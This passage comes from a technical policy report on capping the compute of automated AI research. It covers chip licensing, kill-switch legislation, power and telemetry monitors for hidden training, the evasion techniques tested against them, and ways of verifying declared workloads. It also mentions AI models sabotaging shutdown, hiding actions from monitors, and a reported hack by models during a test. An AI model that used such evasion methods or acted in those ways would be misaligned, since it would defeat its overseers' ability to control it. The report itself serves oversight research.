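Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. They designed it, so they may be optimistic. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator by handling all its traffic. The slowdown could be serious in large training runs, where chips exchange data constantly. When Petrie and colleagues wrote, the security features on Nvidia's accelerators that come closest to FlexHEG did not yet work across several chips at once.

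### How close the hardware is

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates each of its 20 mechanisms on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how far a technology has progressed from an idea (1) to a working system (9). "Currently deployable" corresponds to levels 7 to 9, "near-term" to levels 4 to 6, "requires R&D" to levels 2 and 3, and "speculative" to level 1. These are the ratings most relevant to a limit in the chip:

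| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider cuts off a customer | Currently deployable |
| Companies report training compute above a legal threshold | Currently deployable |
| Software estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Licences built on the security features of existing chips | Near-term |
| The same licences, secure against a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counters in the chip that owners cannot alter | Requires R&D |
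| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Several parties must approve each training run | Speculative |

The ratings come from published literature, so they leave out anything chipmakers have developed privately. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. Sastry and colleagues were more sceptical and called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

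Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use 4 years after that. If work began in January 2027, the limits would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the AI Futures Project's estimates for automated software engineering are right, that would be too late for the period when the group most wants limits. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters in the meantime for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and developing the enclosed designs for international agreements.

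### What Nvidia ships now

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's accelerators have no controls for disabling them remotely and should not have them. The H100 does have several of the parts that a licensing scheme would need, including secret keys, signed firmware, attestation and performance counters. It lacks a protected counter that stops the chip when a licence runs out.

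In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their own servers. Nvidia says it tracks inventory, sends alerts, and checks the chips' health and integrity. It can show where a chip is operating, but TechSpot reported that it cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour remotely.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. The software covered more than 100,000 accelerators at the time, about ten times as many as the example site holds. Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

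Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would make chipmakers track where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. In early December several lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and related measures to the annual defence bill (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

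The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. Operators would need licences for advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected. That sounds close to offline licensing, but Foster has not yet presented a text, and a licence to operate a chip need not limit how many operations the chip performs.

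### Who signs the licences

A company that only wants to limit its own agents can hold the private key itself, provided the agents cannot access it. For an outside check, the key must belong to someone else, such as a regulator, the chipmaker or a group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that under FlexHEG, the power to set a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states.

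The size of the quorum affects who can shut a site down and who can keep it running. Suppose five states control the licences for the example site. If all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut the site down by refusing. If one signature is enough, the operator's own government can keep renewing after the budget has run out. Requiring three signatures would reduce both risks, but it would let a group of three states cut off a rival. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of such joint control, and that it is still unclear who would choose the signatories, how they would store their keys, and what would happen if one of them did not respond.

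The authority might also be unable to respond because of a technical failure or an attack. If the operator requests a renewal when half of a licence for 10^21 operations remains, the site can run for about 14 days without a reply. With licences for 10^20 operations, it can run for about 35 hours. Larger licences make an outage less dangerous but delay a suspension, because the authority has to wait for licences it has already issued to run out. At 40 percent utilisation, the wait is up to 29 days with the larger licences and up to 3 days with the smaller ones.

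A remote stop command would be faster, but the chips would need a connection to receive it, and anyone who stole the authority's key could also send it.

FlexHEG would also depend on outsiders. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless its firmware was updated regularly, perhaps every three months. The updates would fix security flaws and could also change the rules. The operator of the example site would have to trust whoever signed the updates to keep signing them and not to tighten the site's budget without warning.

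### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to be able to stop their AI systems, but it would not build that ability into chips, require licences for chips or set a compute budget. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

In the text that Lieu published, dated 13 July, the bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $100 million would buy about 7.2 × 10^25 operations on H100s, 72 times the research loop's budget. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions every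 year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, including slowing inference, allocating less compute or switching to an earlier version of the model. A company with a working compute budget interface could already take some of these steps.

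The department could order a company to act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The department would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and its order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to save the model's weights and activity records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through audits, remote data or inspections, and report to Congress.

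A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies. But a company earning $20 billion a year from its system takes in about $55 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey unless a court forced it to stop.

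A chip licensing law would need its own version of this appeal. Under the bill, a system keeps running until the government issues an order, which the company can challenge, but under offline licensing the chips stop unless the authority renews their licence. A government could therefore end a company's work by failing to answer its renewal requests. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for decisions, requiring reasons for a refusal and granting short licences during an appeal.

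The bill might not cover the research loop, because if the company used an unreleased model there, outside customers would not have access to it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt about the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The hack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

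As of 26 November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Another bill, the Frontier Act, comes closer to limiting research. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

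John Kennedy tried in September to speed a kill switch bill through the Senate that would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul objected that such a broad requirement could cover medical software and search engines (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Lieu and Moran's cost and revenue tests would exclude most such products. A licence in the chip could not make that distinction, because the same accelerator can run medical software one day and train a model the next.

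### Security holes and abuse

Nvidia argues that hackers could exploit a kill switch. Its accelerators run in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a flaw in one shared control could affect all of them. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence weakened users' trust.

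The comparison with the Clipper Chip fits some designs better than others. That chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas a plain counter does not need to read anyone's data. A guarantee processor does read data, so a flaw in it could expose a company's weights and training data as well as stop its chips. Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source so that anyone can examine it. That would answer Nvidia's complaint about secret controls, but not its complaint that the chip's owner could not refuse them.

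The danger of a single point of failure also depends on how the chip stops. A thief who steals the private key for offline licences can issue new licences but cannot cancel existing ones. The budget would no longer limit anyone, but the medical scanners would keep working. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to stop the authority from renewing licences until the existing ones ran out. In FlexHEG, the circuit that destroys a tampered chip would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Firmware updates are more dangerous, because anyone who could sign a false update might change the rules on every chip that installed it.

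Nvidia's concern about flaws has some basis, since researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a similar hardware feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. Ansari, like Shavit, would settle for tamper-evident chips, which let inspectors find signs of a successful attack. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty with regular inspections, but it is less useful where nobody inspects the chips or where the limit has to stop an AI system immediately.

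Abuse by governments may be harder to prevent than attacks by hackers. A state that controlled the licences for another country's chips could threaten to shut down that country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this, rather than the engineering, the main objection to remote disablement. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, China's internet regulator has already accused Nvidia of hiding kill switches and tracking functions in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies this. Since even a suspected kill switch can cause a dispute, few governments are likely to buy chips with an acknowledged one unless they share control of it. Ansari finds that no proposal for sharing control has a detailed design.

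## What a power meter can show

A power meter works with the chips that data centres already own, whereas limits inside the chip need new hardware that would take years to spread. The meter can sit on the supply cable, outside the control of the operator's software. Data centres already meter their electricity, so Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection of large clusters.

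The parties to a compute budget could use a power meter in three ways. They could set the budget in joules. A verifier could use the energy reading to estimate how many operations ran, or use changes in power over time to judge whether the chips were training a model or only running one.

### Energy as the budget

An energy budget needs a meter that both sides trust and a switch that cuts the power when the total reaches the limit. It can be enforced without anyone knowing what the chips were computing. At the 1 kilowatt per chip and 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, the example loop's 10^24 operations correspond to about 690 megawatt-hours. A meter on the supply to those 1,000 chips could add up the energy and trigger the switch at that total.

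A sudden cut-off would destroy any unsaved work, so the operator would need a warning first. If the warning came when 95 percent of the budget had been used, the loop could run for about another 35 hours.

Capping the power of each chip would spread the budget evenly over the month. Accelerators already allow this. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings from AI workloads, lists configurable limits of 350 to 700 watts for the chips it covers. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) benchmarked H100s and H200s under a series of such caps. A thousand chips capped at 350 watts can use at most 252 megawatt-hours in 30 days, whatever they run. But the operator's own software sets the cap, so a verifier would still want a separate meter. The chips' built-in sensors are not a good substitute. *LLM-PowerTrace* notes that those on the A100 and H100 sample power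 only part of the time.

The main weakness of an energy budget is that chips do more computation per joule as they improve. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, and the H200 about 990 trillion at 700 watts. That is 0.78 trillion operations per joule for the A100 and 1.41 trillion for the H200. An operator who replaced A100s with H200s could do about 1.8 times as much computation on the same budget. The budget would therefore have to fall over time or differ by type of chip.

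Power draw also depends on the workload. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B300, which can draw up to 1,100 watts, drew 36 to 53 percent of that on some image-recognition workloads and 95 to 97 percent on another. If a regulator calculated an energy budget from the chip's maximum power, the workloads that draw less could run for about twice as long as intended.

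This may not matter to an operator who only wants to stop a runaway loop, but a verifier enforcing a limit on the number of operations needs to know how many a given amount of energy could have powered.

### From energy to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated this for the A100. They published the paper in October and revised it in November. Their starting point is a simple equation:

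power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that a chip draws even when it is not computing, mostly for leakage currents, cooling and connections to other components. The energy per operation varies, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and different work switches different numbers of them. The verifier therefore can't simply subtract the overhead and divide by a fixed energy per operation to get the number of operations. The table shows how much each cause of variation changed the energy per operation when the others stayed the same.

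| Cause | Most expensive ÷ least expensive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Longer numbers need more circuitry |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 | Some values make more transistors switch than others |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Fetching data from further away costs more |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) | The energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage |

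Across 60 combinations of data format, values and location, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The location of the data made little difference because the test program did a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetched. It would probably matter more in programs that spend most of their time moving data.

The table leaves out clock speed because a faster chip uses more power but also finishes more operations, and the two effects mostly cancel out. Clock speed still matters indirectly, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

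One power reading can therefore fit very different amounts of work. If a chip draws 300 watts and 80 of them are overhead, the other 220 could power 1.0 × 10^14 operations per second at 2.19 picojoules each, or 2.0 × 10^14 at 1.10 picojoules each. Both energy values are within the range that Kimpson and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic alone. A more accurate meter would not help, because the uncertainty is in how much energy the chip uses per operation.

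### The largest amount a meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues summarise the uncertainty in one number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared compute that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of the operations the chip could execute over the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, a chip with a reading that looks normal may have done undeclared work equal to up to half its capacity.

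To calculate β for the A100, suppose the operator declares some 16-bit work and the verifier has confirmed both that it ran and that it used this format. (Confirming that is a separate problem, which a power meter cannot solve.) Each declared operation could honestly have cost as much as 2.19 picojoules, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. If the operations actually cost 1.10 picojoules, 1.09 picojoules per operation are left over, and undeclared work could have used them. The cheapest operation in the experiments added 0.51 picojoules to the total. Each declared operation therefore leaves enough energy for up to s undeclared ones:

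s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

The overhead leaves some energy unexplained too. An A100 with no declared work running drew between 59.8 and 101.0 watts, depending on its state and allowing for meter error. The range is 41.2 watts, and the chip's peak 16-bit rate is 312 trillion operations per second, so the overhead could hide this share of its capacity:

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^-12 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 0.26

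Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. The energy reading is consistent with undeclared work of up to s × h + b. But that work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves at most 1 − h of the time free. The A100 executes 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, a ratio that Kimpson and colleagues call γ (gamma), so it could execute up to γ × (1 − h) of undeclared 8-bit work in the free time. Undeclared work cannot exceed the lower of these two limits.

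| Declared work (h) | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Undeclared work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work leaves more energy unexplained but less free time. The worst case is where the two limits are equal:

s × h + b = γ × (1 − h)

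This gives h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), or about 0.42. Substituting it into either side gives

β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

So the meter cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the undeclared work may use a faster format. The example loop's 40 percent utilisation is close to the worst case.

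The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all used as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible for any real schedule. Kimpson and colleagues constructed schedules on a second A100 and compared their energy use with that of honest runs. The most successful schedule passed the meter's test while hiding 0.41 of the chip's capacity, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allows for that amount of declared work. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

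Over 30 days, even 0.41 of one A100's peak throughput comes to about 3.3 × 10^20 operations, enough to train two of the 1-billion-parameter candidate models in the earlier example.

### What other checks add

A verifier can lower β by learning more about the chip or by making assumptions about what the operator would want to hide. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Added check or assumption | What it changes | β |
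|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | Limits the cost of declared work to 1.10–2.19 picojoules per operation | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock speed and the location of the data | Removes the uncertainty about voltage and data movement | Not calculated |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips | Replaces the range of costs with a measured one, accurate to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
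| Undeclared work resembles a layer of a real language model | Raises the minimum cost of an undeclared operation from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | Narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the work reduces β the most, but it depends on the row above it. If the verifier does not know the clock speed, it does not know the voltage either, so its re-run may use a different amount of energy from the operator's, and β would stay at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for observing the clock that is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might eventually work, because circuits give off radio waves at their clock frequency.

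The result also depends on how closely the verifier's chips match the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of those on the first, but nobody has tested chips of another generation or with different cooling. If the mismatch were 0.2 picojoules per operation instead of 0.05, re-running the work would reduce β only to 0.54.

The last two rows are assumptions about the operator that the verifier would have to justify. The minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues measured an 8-bit version of one layer of a language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. It seems reasonable to expect useful undeclared work to use more energy than multiplying zeros, but they do not claim that all of it would use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They also calculated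 β on the assumption that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, as large training runs usually do. β is then 0.66 with only the format check and 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work.

These figures apply to a single A100, and Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for a whole site. They also assume a perfect meter. Their energy readings came from the counter inside the chip, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure, so they allowed for an error of 5 percent in the overhead. A meter on the supply cable would also record cooling and losses in the power supply, which would make β larger. Their platform did not let them vary the voltage, and doing so would probably increase β further.

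On this evidence, a power meter is a weak way to count operations. But β uses only the total energy over a period, and how power draw varies within that period contains other information.

### The rhythm of training

When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Four papers between June and November have begun to fill that gap. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers a single meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole site.

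In a large training run, many chips work in step. They compute for part of a second, exchange their results, and start again. Computing takes more power than communicating, so their total power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers have no common schedule because requests arrive and finish at different times, so their power use fluctuates irregularly.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when the network is congested. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, a method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent once the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Their own detector follows the rhythm as it moves:

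1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median for that range.
3. It picks one frequency from each piece so that the sequence has the highest possible total strength, minus a penalty for every jump. The penalty favours rhythms that change slowly.
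4. It reports training if the average score exceeds a threshold.

This method of following a faint, wandering signal comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Kimpson and colleagues chose the threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute recordings would raise a false alarm when the site's main workload was inference. At that threshold, the detector caught every training run with a steady or moderately variable rhythm, and 96 percent of those with the largest drift they tested.

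The meter doesn't need to be especially fast, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful, because each reading combined the high and low parts of a cycle, hiding the difference between them. A meter that records only the total for each billing period would be useless for this purpose.

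At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 periods. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive periods and raise an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for an honest site. They designed this test to raise a false alarm for at most one honest site in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

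They also tried eight ways of concealing a run, at 46 settings in all, and the detector caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of them. A further variant, the most effective concealment they found, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the combined test caught 87 percent of the runs that used it. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining runs.

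In trials with a language model of only 30 million parameters, the two strongest concealment methods needed 93 and 267 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. If the lower figure held for the example loop's training, work that normally takes 10^24 operations would take 1.93 × 10^24. The operator would have to find the extra computing capacity, and using it might attract attention in other ways. The overhead could be quite different for a large model.

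The more serious limitation is that every power recording in the detection tests was simulated. The training simulation builds on a published model of data-centre power. That model's developers could compare it only loosely with real sites because companies keep detailed measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The detection rates are therefore predictions until somebody tests the method at a working data centre.

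The detector also responds to any strong rhythm, whether or not it comes from training. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers simulated recordings of five activities other than training, including a regular pattern of customer requests and an oscillation in a chip's own power controller. Every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of each activity's recordings as training. Ordinary bulk evaluation of a model might have a similar rhythm. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the site but does not prove that the operator broke the agreement.

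Sites may also install batteries or other equipment to smooth their power use, since the swings from training can cause problems for the electricity grid. Enough smoothing would remove the rhythm from the site's meter readings. The verifier would then need a second meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

### Sensors closer to the chip

A sensor on a single chip picks up far more detail than one at the site's entrance. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their main dataset had 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training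 was a short drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained only on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised the fourth result to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

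Chips also produce readings of their own condition, which can be collected without extra equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It needs no access to the code, data or model weights. In tests of 162 workloads on nine Nvidia chip models, it was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training.

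The researchers then improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. In the last round, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier. The improved classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it had not yet seen, and all of them once it had. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide because communication between the chips revealed it, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

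Software under the operator's control handles these readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against an operator only if the hardware signs the readings and protects them from tampering, which current chips do not do well enough. A cloud provider watching a customer can trust the readings more easily, because the customer does not control the machine that reports them. An AI agent that can launch jobs but cannot change the host software is in much the same position, so an operator could use this kind of monitoring on its own research loop without waiting for new chips.

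*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), dated 24 November, is the newest of these papers. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU during the work the operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The system then flagged anything that looked different, so the verifier did not need examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

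This approach depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake. Other faults in the recording are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work. A verifier can check for this kind of failure by running some known training to see whether the monitor flags it. In that test, the faulty monitor flagged 0.17 percent of known training, while the working one flagged all of it. But Kimpson found that this check does not expose every corrupted recording, so the verifier would also have to supervise the recording closely.

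These tests used a small model and a narrow range of permitted work, and nobody tried to tailor a disguise to this monitor. A commercial site runs many models and changes them often, so the verifier might need a new recording after each change.

| Source | Where the sensor is | Tested on | Result without concealment | Result against the hardest concealment | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
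| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to a rack or site | Simulated recordings | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day | Training with a common rhythm |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Physical access |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% | Readings that the operator cannot forge |
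| Kimpson | Power cables of one chip | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9% | A clean recording of permitted work |

### Finding the research loop

These methods distinguish training from inference, but they don't detect research itself. The example loop does a lot of both training and inference, so even a perfect training detector would miss the loop's inference, including the attempts that models produce in reinforcement learning. A meter that counts only weight updates would miss it too.

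The site-level detector may also miss small experiments, because it depends on many chips pausing together to exchange results. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. If the loop trained its small candidates on one chip each, as Anthropic's agents did, its training would probably be hidden by the power fluctuations of the other 9,000 chips. Even one synchronised run on all 1,000 of the loop's chips would be only about a tenth of the site's load, whereas the main training run in the simulations was always at least a fifth.

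Sensors on individual chips could find smaller runs, but they would produce many false alarms. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 percent, the 9,000 chips doing permitted work would cause about 275 false alarms in every 30-second measurement. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if it were typical, the same chips would cause about 1,000 an hour. A verifier could act only after repeated alarms from the same chip, but it would then miss some short experiments.

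The verifier could put probes on a random sample of chips instead of on every chip. If the operator secretly used 900 of the 9,000 chips for training, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of them, provided the operator did not know which chips the verifier was watching. If the operator used only nine chips, the chance would be about 5 percent.

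## Checking that declared work was done as declared

The calculation of β took it for granted that the declared work really ran, which Kimpson and colleagues leave to other methods to confirm. Those methods start from a receipt, a signed record of a workload and the compute it used. For one small candidate model in the research loop, the receipt might contain:

- hashes of the starting weights, the training data, the code and the final weights
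- the settings, including the number format and the random seed
- the claimed compute, 1.2 × 10^20 operations
- the operator's signature

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an operator can commit to a file without handing it over.

This section covers whether such a receipt is true. Whether the operator also ran jobs without receipts is a separate question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem the same way.

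An operator can use false receipts to understate how much computation went to research, so that more research fits into the budget. It can also overstate the computation used for customer service, to account for time when the chips were in fact doing research.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. It can produce a receipt as follows:

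1. The chipmaker puts a secret key into the chip.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The chip hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved.
5. The approved program runs the job and signs the receipt.

The verifier then knows which program wrote the receipt, but it has to trust the chipmaker and the enclave's design, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of ways to check AI services.

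Attestation is fast where the hardware supports the whole job, but large models often don't fit in an enclave. In tests by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026), even a fairly small image model took 211 seconds to train in an enclave, compared with 7 seconds outside. Some accelerators have their own protected mode. According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia had suggested by April 2025 that its next generation would extend this mode to jobs on several chips.

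Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach, but they list unsolved problems. Even if the verifier knows the system software is genuine, it still has to work out which code, model and data the chip is using, and the operator may have disguised them. The verifier also needs a way to check that the physical chip matches its published design.

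### Re-running a random sample

A verifier who does not trust the operator's hardware can repeat some of the work elsewhere:

1. The operator divides its declared work into segments, stores what is needed to repeat each one, and gives the verifier the hashes.
2. The verifier chooses segments at random.
3. The operator supplies the files for those segments.
4. The verifier checks the files against the hashes, runs the segments on chips it trusts, and compares the results.

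The verifier must choose which segments to check only after it has the hashes, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could do those segments honestly and invent the rest.

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of segments are false and 300 are chosen at random and re-run, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of segments hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

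| False segments | Segments re-run | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If the research loop's 10^24 operations were split into 10,000 equal segments, re-running 300 of them would take 3 percent of the original compute, or about 29 chips for 30 days. With a million segments, one chip could re-run 300 in under nine days, but the operator would have to store a hundred times as many starting points. One percent of the budget is still 10^22 operations, enough to train about 80 of the small candidate models, so a verifier who wants to detect amounts of that size needs a larger sample.

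The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed only half of them, the 95 percent chance of detection would fall to 78 percent. Honest segments can also fail the test. If 1 percent of them did, 300 re-runs would produce about three false alarms, and the verifier would have to test those segments again before accusing anyone.

A matching result does not show when the computation ran, so an operator could present last month's customer conversations as this month's work. The verifier can prevent this by collecting the hashes as the work happens and comparing them with earlier ones.

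### Why an honest re-run gives different results

The simplest test would be to require that a rerun produce identical output, but work done as declared often fails it. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

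The order of the calculations depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different answers. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. Special software can remove most of this variation if the model, program and type of chip stay the same, but large services mix several types of chip and program.

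DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, allows for this noise. It relies on how models choose tokens. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software then calculates

score = logit + temperature × random noise

and picks the token with the highest score. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the output is. The noise comes from a random seed, so anyone with the seed can generate the same noise again.

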